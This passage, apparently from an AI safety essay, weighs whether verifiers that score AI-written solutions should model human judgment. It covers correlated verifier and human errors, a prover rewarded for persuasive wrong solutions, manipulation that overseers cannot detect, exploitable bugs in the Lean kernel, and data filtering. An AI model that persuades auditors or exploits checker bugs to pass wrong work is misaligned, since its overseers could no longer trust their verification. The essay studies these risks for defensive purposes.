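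A verifier can also share the prover's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers when it would make the same mistake itself. The human audit can catch these errors, provided that people don't make them too.

### Whether correctness labels make the mistakes less human

Belief bias is a useful test because people and language models both have it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside instruction-tuned models. They found one direction in the activations for "valid" and another for "plausible". The cosine similarity between these directions was 0.53 to 0.64, compared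 with −0.17 to 0.13 between "valid" and two unrelated concepts. Pushing the activations along the plausibility direction changed the models' verdicts on validity.

Whether a conclusion is true can strongly affect a model's verdict on whether the argument is valid. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it correctly rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions. Writing out its reasoning raised the second figure to 87%. A verifier with this flaw would make the same mistake as its human auditors without estimating what anyone believes.

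The closest evidence on whether correct labels remove such mistakes comes from Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi's *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024). They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-3 8B on correct answers to syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises. Before fine-tuning, the model tended to fail on the same types of syllogism as people, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Fine-tuning lowered the correlation to −0.07 and raised accuracy on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions from 53% to 99%. Putting correct examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning left the correlation at 0.55 or higher.

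This is encouraging for correctness labels, but the fine-tuned model made so few mistakes that there was little to correlate. The training syllogisms also used nonsense words, so believability could not help the model predict the answer. In an ordinary set of solutions, believable conclusions are often correct, so a verifier would gain from relying on believability. The model also chose conclusions from a list rather than scoring someone else's reasoning.

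Strong models may show little belief bias only because they rarely make mistakes on tests of it. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B was 47 percentage points more accurate when logic agreed with intuition than when the two conflicted, and Llama 3.3 70B was 32 points more accurate. The gap was less than 2 points for four models that were almost always right. Researchers would need problems hard enough to make a strong verifier fail before they could tell whether it errs like a person.

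An audit can also lose its independence after training, if the auditor sees the verifier's reasoning. Shi and colleagues found that when people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with short rationales, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, down from 36.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only that would have missed the loss. The groups were not set up as a controlled experiment, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found something similar for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Auditors should probably judge a solution before they read a verifier's written check, wherever the verifier's weights came from.

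### Manipulation through the prover

A system with a good psychological model of people could use it to predict their mistakes, hide its activities or influence them. A verifier can't do any of this directly, but its scores can reward a prover for persuading people.

Suppose a prover earns the verifier's raw score $z$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its initial model $\pi_0$. The best policy under this reward is

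$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{z(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example with two signals, predicted human acceptance added or subtracted about 2.2 from the raw score. If the verifier's direct check rates two wrong solutions the same, but one is persuasive and the other isn't, the persuasive one scores 4.4 higher. With $\beta=1$, the ideal prover's odds of writing the persuasive solution rather than the other are then 81 times the initial model's. If the verifier ignored predicted acceptance, the odds would be the same as the initial model's. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and no experiment described here has measured the effect.

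The formula also separates the verifier's contribution from the prover's. A prover pretrained on human text already has a good deal of information about what persuades people, which is part of $\pi_0$. The verifier adds little to that information but rewards the prover for using it. Without that reward, a prover looking for weaknesses would be more likely to exploit quirks of the network through errors that people easily catch, like the solution that said November has 11 days.

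A prover without human pretraining would have to use the verifier's scores alone to learn what persuades people, so a human-like verifier would supply both that information and the reward for acting on it. But if developers have already tuned the prover on human ratings, they have rewarded approval directly, and the verifier may add little.

### Bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant thought ordinary programming errors might make the first very capable system differ from its design, and they wanted such errors to be as harmless as possible. If a bug reversed the sign of a system's objective, they would much rather that objective be solving puzzles than something closely tied to human preferences.

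A reversed sign would be a fairly mild problem for a verifier. The prover would learn to write wrong solutions that people also reject, so its developers would soon notice. A fault that disables only the verifier's direct check would be worse. Suppose the software cuts off the ends of long solutions, where the errors tend to be. In the two-signal example, the verifier would then give every persuasive solution a 90% chance of being correct, because predicted acceptance is its only remaining signal. A verifier that didn't use acceptance would output 50%, and a run of such scores would look suspicious.

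Developers might also accidentally make the verifier's scores depend on a human model it had not been using, for instance by later fine-tuning the verifier on human ratings. The plot-twist experiment suggests this could happen quickly.

Kumar and Garrabrant also mentioned that if an AI system cares about human values, people could threaten those values to make it comply. This danger doesn't apply to a verifier, because it doesn't pursue human values and can't respond to a threat.

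### Telling harmless human modelling from manipulation

By 2021, Garrabrant's strongest reason for avoiding human models was that he saw no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. The 2019 post left this reason out. He did think that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. If he is right, overseers would do better to forbid all human modelling, because they could at least detect violations.

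A stored human model weakens this rule even if the verdicts never depend on it. Finding a representation of human judgment would be a clear warning in a network that had never been exposed to human data. But if nearly every pretrained verifier has such a representation, finding one is almost no evidence about whether this verifier uses it. Overseers would then have to test whether the verifier uses it, which is the harder kind of test that Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

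Testing whether a verifier uses a model of human judgment should still be easier than running the same test on a general-purpose agent, because a verifier outputs only one number. But the test involves erasing what predicts human acceptance, and erasing one concept can damage another that lies in a similar direction. If the directions for plausibility and validity have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the first shortens the second by 20%. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi reduced the influence of plausibility while improving accuracy, so a correction may still be possible despite the overlap.

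The rule also has to cover the whole system. If the prover were an ordinary language model, a verifier with no human model would provide little of the benefit Garrabrant wanted, because overseers would still have to judge what the prover was doing with its own model of people.

### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

The two remaining dangers, unexpected agents and simulated minds, could arise inside the network whether or not they affect a score. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that modelling humans makes unexpected agents slightly more likely, because people pursue goals. They gave no comparable estimate for simulated minds.

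Both dangers require a model detailed enough to resemble a person, and a rough estimate of whether the average marker would accept a solution seems very far from that. The same concerns probably apply more strongly to a language model used as the prover.

### The case for a human-like verifier

Some people may want a verifier that reads solutions the way people do, because a prover trained against it might write solutions that people can check. Whether this improves the audit depends on how much of the correlation comes from the human model.

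Suppose a human-like verifier leads to readable solutions. The person and the verifier each miss 10% of the wrong solutions, and their misses correlate at 0.5, so 5.5% of the wrong solutions get past both. Now suppose a verifier without a human model leads to solutions that are hard to read, and the person's miss rate doubles to 20%, which the results from OpenAI's contractors make plausible. If the verifier still misses 10% and the misses are now independent, only 2% get past both, and the verifier without a human model is clearly better.

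But the varying difficulty of solutions would probably keep the misses correlated. With different miss rates $p_V$ and $p_H$ for the verifier and the person, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Vp_H+\rho\sqrt{p_V(1-p_V)\,p_H(1-p_H)}$$

If removing the human model lowers the correlation only from 0.5 to 0.4, both miss 6.8%, and the human-like verifier is better. The two verifiers are equally good if removing it lowers the correlation to about 0.29. Nobody has measured how much of the correlation a verifier's human model causes, so we can't yet confidently weigh the argument for independence against the argument for legibility.

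Developers might be able to avoid this choice by training one network to score correctness and another to score legibility, and rewarding legibility only in solutions that pass the correctness check. The second network could then model people in detail without making a wrong solution pass, although it might still favour the more persuasive of the wrong solutions that the first network missed.

Shah argued more broadly for accepting human models. He thought that human oversight of how a system reasons could reduce risk enough to justify letting the system pick up more information about people. Without that oversight, a system might learn to reason in ways nobody understands. He accepted that avoiding human models could be safer for systems somewhat more capable than people. For much more capable systems he expected the opposite, because a system with goals of its own could learn about people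 quickly once it had a reason to.

That last concern applies to agents and not to a network that only scores solutions, but the point about oversight is relevant here. People who mark individual steps can correct a verifier that accepts bad reasoning because the final number is right. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was larger, but he argued that they were different in kind and that researchers had neglected the option of avoiding human models.

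The table sets out what each danger requires and how far correctness labels help.

| Danger | What it requires | Do correctness labels reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Shared errors, whether from a used human model or another cause | Partly, if training includes wrong solutions that people accept and the network can detect the errors |
| A prover that learns to persuade | A used human model and a prover trained on the scores | Partly, under the same conditions |
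| Bugs that make scores depend on human approval | A used human model, or a stored one that later training connects to the score | Partly for a used model, very little for a stored one |
| Threats | A system that pursues human values and can respond | The danger doesn't apply to a verifier |
| Manipulation that overseers can't tell from harmless modelling | A stored human model, plus a system able to manipulate, such as the prover | Very little, unless training is long enough to erase the model |
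| Simulated minds and unexpected agents | A very detailed human model, used or not | Very little, but the danger is probably small already |

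## Verifiers that never learned from human writing

If a verifier's starting weights contain a model of human judgment, developers could instead start from weights that were never trained on human writing. Training on correctness labels would then have no such model to remove, and overseers wouldn't face the difficult task of testing whether the verifier uses its human model or merely stores it. A verifier is also well suited to training without human text, because it doesn't have to hold a conversation or guess what its users want.

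Developers have at least four ways to try this, which differ a good deal in how much human information they leave in place.

| Verifier | Human information that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The statement to prove and the checker's own rules | Someone has to put the problem and the solution into a formal language |
| Hand-written checking program | The programmer's choice of test | A new program for each kind of task, if a short test exists at all |
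| Network trained from random weights | Traces in the training problems and solutions | Weaker performance unless synthetic data are plentiful |
| Language model pretrained on filtered text | Whatever the filter misses, which is probably a lot | A full pretraining run and the loss of useful text |

### STEM AI

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns whole AI systems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model that developers would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internals, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons to avoid human models. The main benefit he mentions is that such a system would be much less able to trick people.

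The word "purely" rules out the usual verifier, a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, because its pretraining data covered many other subjects. Hubinger says little more about the data. Even a physics textbook contains information about people, since its author wrote it for students and had to anticipate what they would misunderstand. The strictest reading would allow only problems in formal notation with labels generated by a program. The transparency tools could also detect human information that the choice of data failed to keep out.

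Several of Hubinger's worries apply mainly to systems that act. He thought the best-performing STEM AIs would probably, in the limit, have goals that put them at odds with people. He also pointed out that a model confined to its own subject could still create other models that weren't. A network that takes in a solution and outputs one number has far less opportunity to act on such goals or create other models.

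Competitiveness is a more serious problem for verifiers. Hubinger asked whether a leading developer could train such a system without losing its lead, and thought this depended on how hard scientific problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with language. AI systems now prove very hard theorems, but those that produced the 2026 results are mostly language models that learned from human text, so their success isn't evidence that a system without such text would be competitive.

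He also asked whether the finished system would do what people want from advanced AI. STEM AI might cure diseases, but it was the only one of his 11 proposals that couldn't help align other AI systems, because its safety depends on not modeling people. A verifier with the same restriction could score a proof, but not a plan whose correctness depends on what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a similar difficulty, which is that someone would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't refer to humans, without help from any system that models humans.

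### Formal proof checkers

Mathematics has the most complete solution to that difficulty. Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A statement is a data type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the expression has the right type, using fixed logical rules and a few axioms. The kernel has no learned weights, so pretraining can't have left anything in it.

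This has a simple consequence for shared errors. Let $C$ record whether a formal proof really establishes its formal statement. A kernel without bugs accepts the proof exactly when it does, so

$$V=C\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(V;H\mid C)=0$$

Once $C$ is known, the kernel's verdict $V$ is known too, and the human verdict $H$ can't add anything.

Formal checking now covers much more than it did when Hubinger wrote. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at the startup Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

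*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a formalization that followed the original human proof but could not do so everywhere. Most of the problems the team found in the published arguments were small, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but another 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial of these made the team take a different route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The checker blocked problems that human authors and reviewers had let into print, which is fairly direct evidence of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an audit.

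Other projects are on a similar scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof with 29,511 theorems, which a team of agents completed in about eleven days. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom's agents also translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it the day after the announcement.

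Checking the Fermat proof from a clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Writing the formal proof takes even more work, and the agents that now do it are language models, which carry information from the human writing they were trained on. This is less of a problem because the kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds, so a prover trained against it gets no reward for being persuasive.

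Such a prover could still earn reward by finding a bug in the kernel. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted Lean proof that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$, you always reach 1. As IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) recounts, the proof included no example of a number that fails to reach 1, and its author later discovered that the same method would make Lean accept a plain falsehood. The kernel had skipped a check on certain nested data types. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the bug report.

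A human reader probably wouldn't make that mistake, so people could still have caught it. Other versions of the kernel, which programmers have written in several languages, might catch it too. Anthropic ran one of them, a Rust program called nanoda, on its Fermat proof. But Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment gives us reason to doubt that these versions are fully independent.

### Checking programs written by hand

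Lean's rules are general, but a programmer can also write a verifier for one task. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give an answer together with a proof that a fixed checking program accepts. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both.

Suppose the numbers are $a$ and $b$ and the model answers $g$. It also supplies two whole numbers $u$ and $v$ for which

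$$ua+vb=g$$

The program checks that $ua+vb=g$ and that $g$ divides both $a$ and $b$. Any number that divides both $a$ and $b$ also divides $ua+vb$, so no common divisor can be larger than $g$. For 48 and 18, the model can answer 6 and supply $u=-1$ and $v=3$, because $-48+54=6$. If it answered 3, no integers $u$ and $v$ would work, since $48u+18v$ is always a multiple of 6.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) classes this among the schemes whose verifiers are hand-crafted rather than learned. The checking program is a few lines of arithmetic and contains no information about what anyone believes. Its guarantee holds for every input, however hard the prover tries to cheat, whereas the model's own reliability is an average over the kind of problem it trained on.

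This works because there is a known short test for the greatest common divisor. A word problem about paint has no such test. A program can check the division in a solution, but it can't check whether division was the right operation without reading the problem, which a language model learns to do from human text.

### Networks trained from random weights

A learned verifier could in principle get past this limit without pretraining on human writing. The clearest success is in board games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a network from random weights to choose moves and to predict the winner from a given position. The labels for the predictions were the results of games the program played against itself. The part of the network that predicts the winner is close to a correctness-trained verifier, because the rules of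 Go determine each label without anyone's approval.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but played much worse. The self-taught program won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In Go, then, leaving out human data made the network worse at predicting human moves but better at evaluating positions.

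Go has exact rules and an endless supply of games, and the toy tasks of Anil and colleagues had similar advantages. In theorem proving, early evidence suggested that models did worse without pretraining on human writing. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained language models to write proofs in Metamath, an older formal system. A model with about 700 million parameters proved roughly 32% of held-out theorems when it started from random weights, and about 43% after pretraining on code, mathematical papers and mathematical forum posts. Pretraining on ordinary web text gave much of the same benefit.

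By contrast, a later geometry paper, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), found that language models trained from random weights performed about as well as models fine-tuned after learning from mathematical text. A program produced the training data for both by generating random diagrams and deriving theorems from them. The full system, which pairs such models with a hand-written deduction program, solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

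A likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Metamath's library had only tens of thousands of proofs, while the geometry program could generate many millions. If that is right, human text mostly made up for a shortage of examples, and developers could do without it wherever a program can generate enough examples. But the two studies also differ in subject and method, and both trained models to write proofs or parts of proofs. No study seems to have compared verifiers trained on the same labels with and without pretraining.

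Verifiers of ordinary written solutions would probably perform much worse if they had never learned from human writing. Even ending its training to predict contractors' solutions made Cobbe and colleagues' verifier worse. A network starting from random weights would have to learn English as well as arithmetic from its training set, which would still consist of human or human-like writing.

Keeping to formal notation avoids that problem, but Lean can already check complete formal proofs exactly, so nobody needs a learned verifier for them. A network trained from random weights would be more useful where a program can determine the outcome only slowly or only afterwards. For instance, it could estimate whether someone can complete a half-finished formal proof, or whether an engineering design will pass a long simulation. These tasks are valuable, but they are a small share of what developers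 want verifiers to do.

### Filtering the pretraining text

Developers who want a verifier that reads English might instead keep pretraining but remove the text that teaches a network about people. Filtering can work very well on narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after pretraining, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

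This durability would be useful in a verifier, because later fine-tuning would be less likely to restore a model of human judgment as quickly as retraining restored the plot twists. The filtered models could still use information on biological threats when it was in the prompt, but a verifier's input is a problem and a solution, which seldom explain how people judge things.

Filtering can also remove knowledge of a broader subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data, which damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. The method worked better as models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered models did only about as well as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

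Knowledge of people is much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of medicine. A filter for biological threats can search for pathogens and laboratory methods, which most documents don't mention. But nearly every document has an author who chose what to explain and what to leave out, and a network that predicts the document well has to learn something about those choices. Almost every line of a story, review, argument or email is about people. Mathematical papers are less about people, but mathematicians still call some steps obvious and spell out others, which is evidence about what readers will accept.

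A filter strict enough to remove all this would leave little beyond formal proofs, tables of data and code without comments. It would also remove most of the English, and the developer would be close to training a network from random weights on synthetic data.

A narrower filter that removes only text in which people judge solutions, such as marked homework, forum corrections and reviews of proofs, seems more practical. The model would still learn a good deal about people, including their beliefs and attention, and might infer from that how they judge solutions, but it would have less direct evidence. Researchers could measure the effect by training the same probe for human acceptance on filtered and unfiltered models. The removed text may also be the best material for learning to find mistakes, so the filter could easily weaken the verifier's direct check and make it rely more on whatever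 model of people it still has.

### What people still have to decide

Even the Lean kernel leaves something to human judgment. It determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to choose the statement and decide whether it captures what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean might be

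$$\forall\,a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge 3\;\rightarrow\;a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

This statement is false, although it looks right. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, so the project would fail. A statement that was too weak would be worse, since the kernel would accept a proof of something less than people wanted.

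How much a person has to read varies widely. For the Fermat project, Anthropic's staff wrote a single line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and an outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Many of those lines define the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

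He considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably drop a real group from the list and so make the theorem false. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, adding an entry that doesn't belong would leave it true, so the proof is weaker evidence against that kind of mistake.

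With formal checking, people therefore audit the statement instead of the proof. For OpenAI's partial solution of the Yang–Mills problem in physics, five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Errors that come naturally to people can still get through this audit. If a language model trained on human text drafts a statement and a person reviews it, both may forget to account for zero.

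Calling a paper "checked in Lean" also doesn't guarantee that its main theorem was checked. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the theorems it released in October 2026, but according to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

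The obvious way to verify ordinary written solutions with Lean is to have a language model translate each solution into Lean and accept the solution if the code passes. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. ChatGPT was asked to translate a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which fails at $x=0$. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and wrote a valid Lean proof, so a verifier built this way would have accepted a solution with a serious mistake.

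They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

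Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, though not one that is usually good enough. Today, any such translator would be a pretrained language model, which brings a human model back into the verification system even though the kernel has none. Developers could limit this problem by having the translator finalize the formal statement before it sees the solution, so that a persuasive solution can't influence what the kernel checks.

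Even perfectly written statements would still contain some information about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a mass transit system's specification has to refer to human needs, and that puzzles leak more about their designers if the designers tuned them to resemble problems people care about. They also mention work by Shah and others on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, if a vase in a room is unbroken, the people who use the room have probably been taking care not to break it.

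Such information can affect only a verifier that learns. The Lean kernel processes a statement about prime numbers the same way no matter who chose it or why, but a network trained from random weights could pick up regularities in its training problems. It would learn from school word problems that people buy paint and share lemonade, and that the answers tend to be small, convenient numbers. These facts concern humans but reveal very little about which wrong solutions a person would accept. The incorrect solutions in the training set are a more likely source of that information, particularly if a prover wrote them to be convincing. A developer could keep it out by making random changes to correct solutions to generate the incorrect ones, but the verifier would then get no practice with the kind of mistake that fools people.
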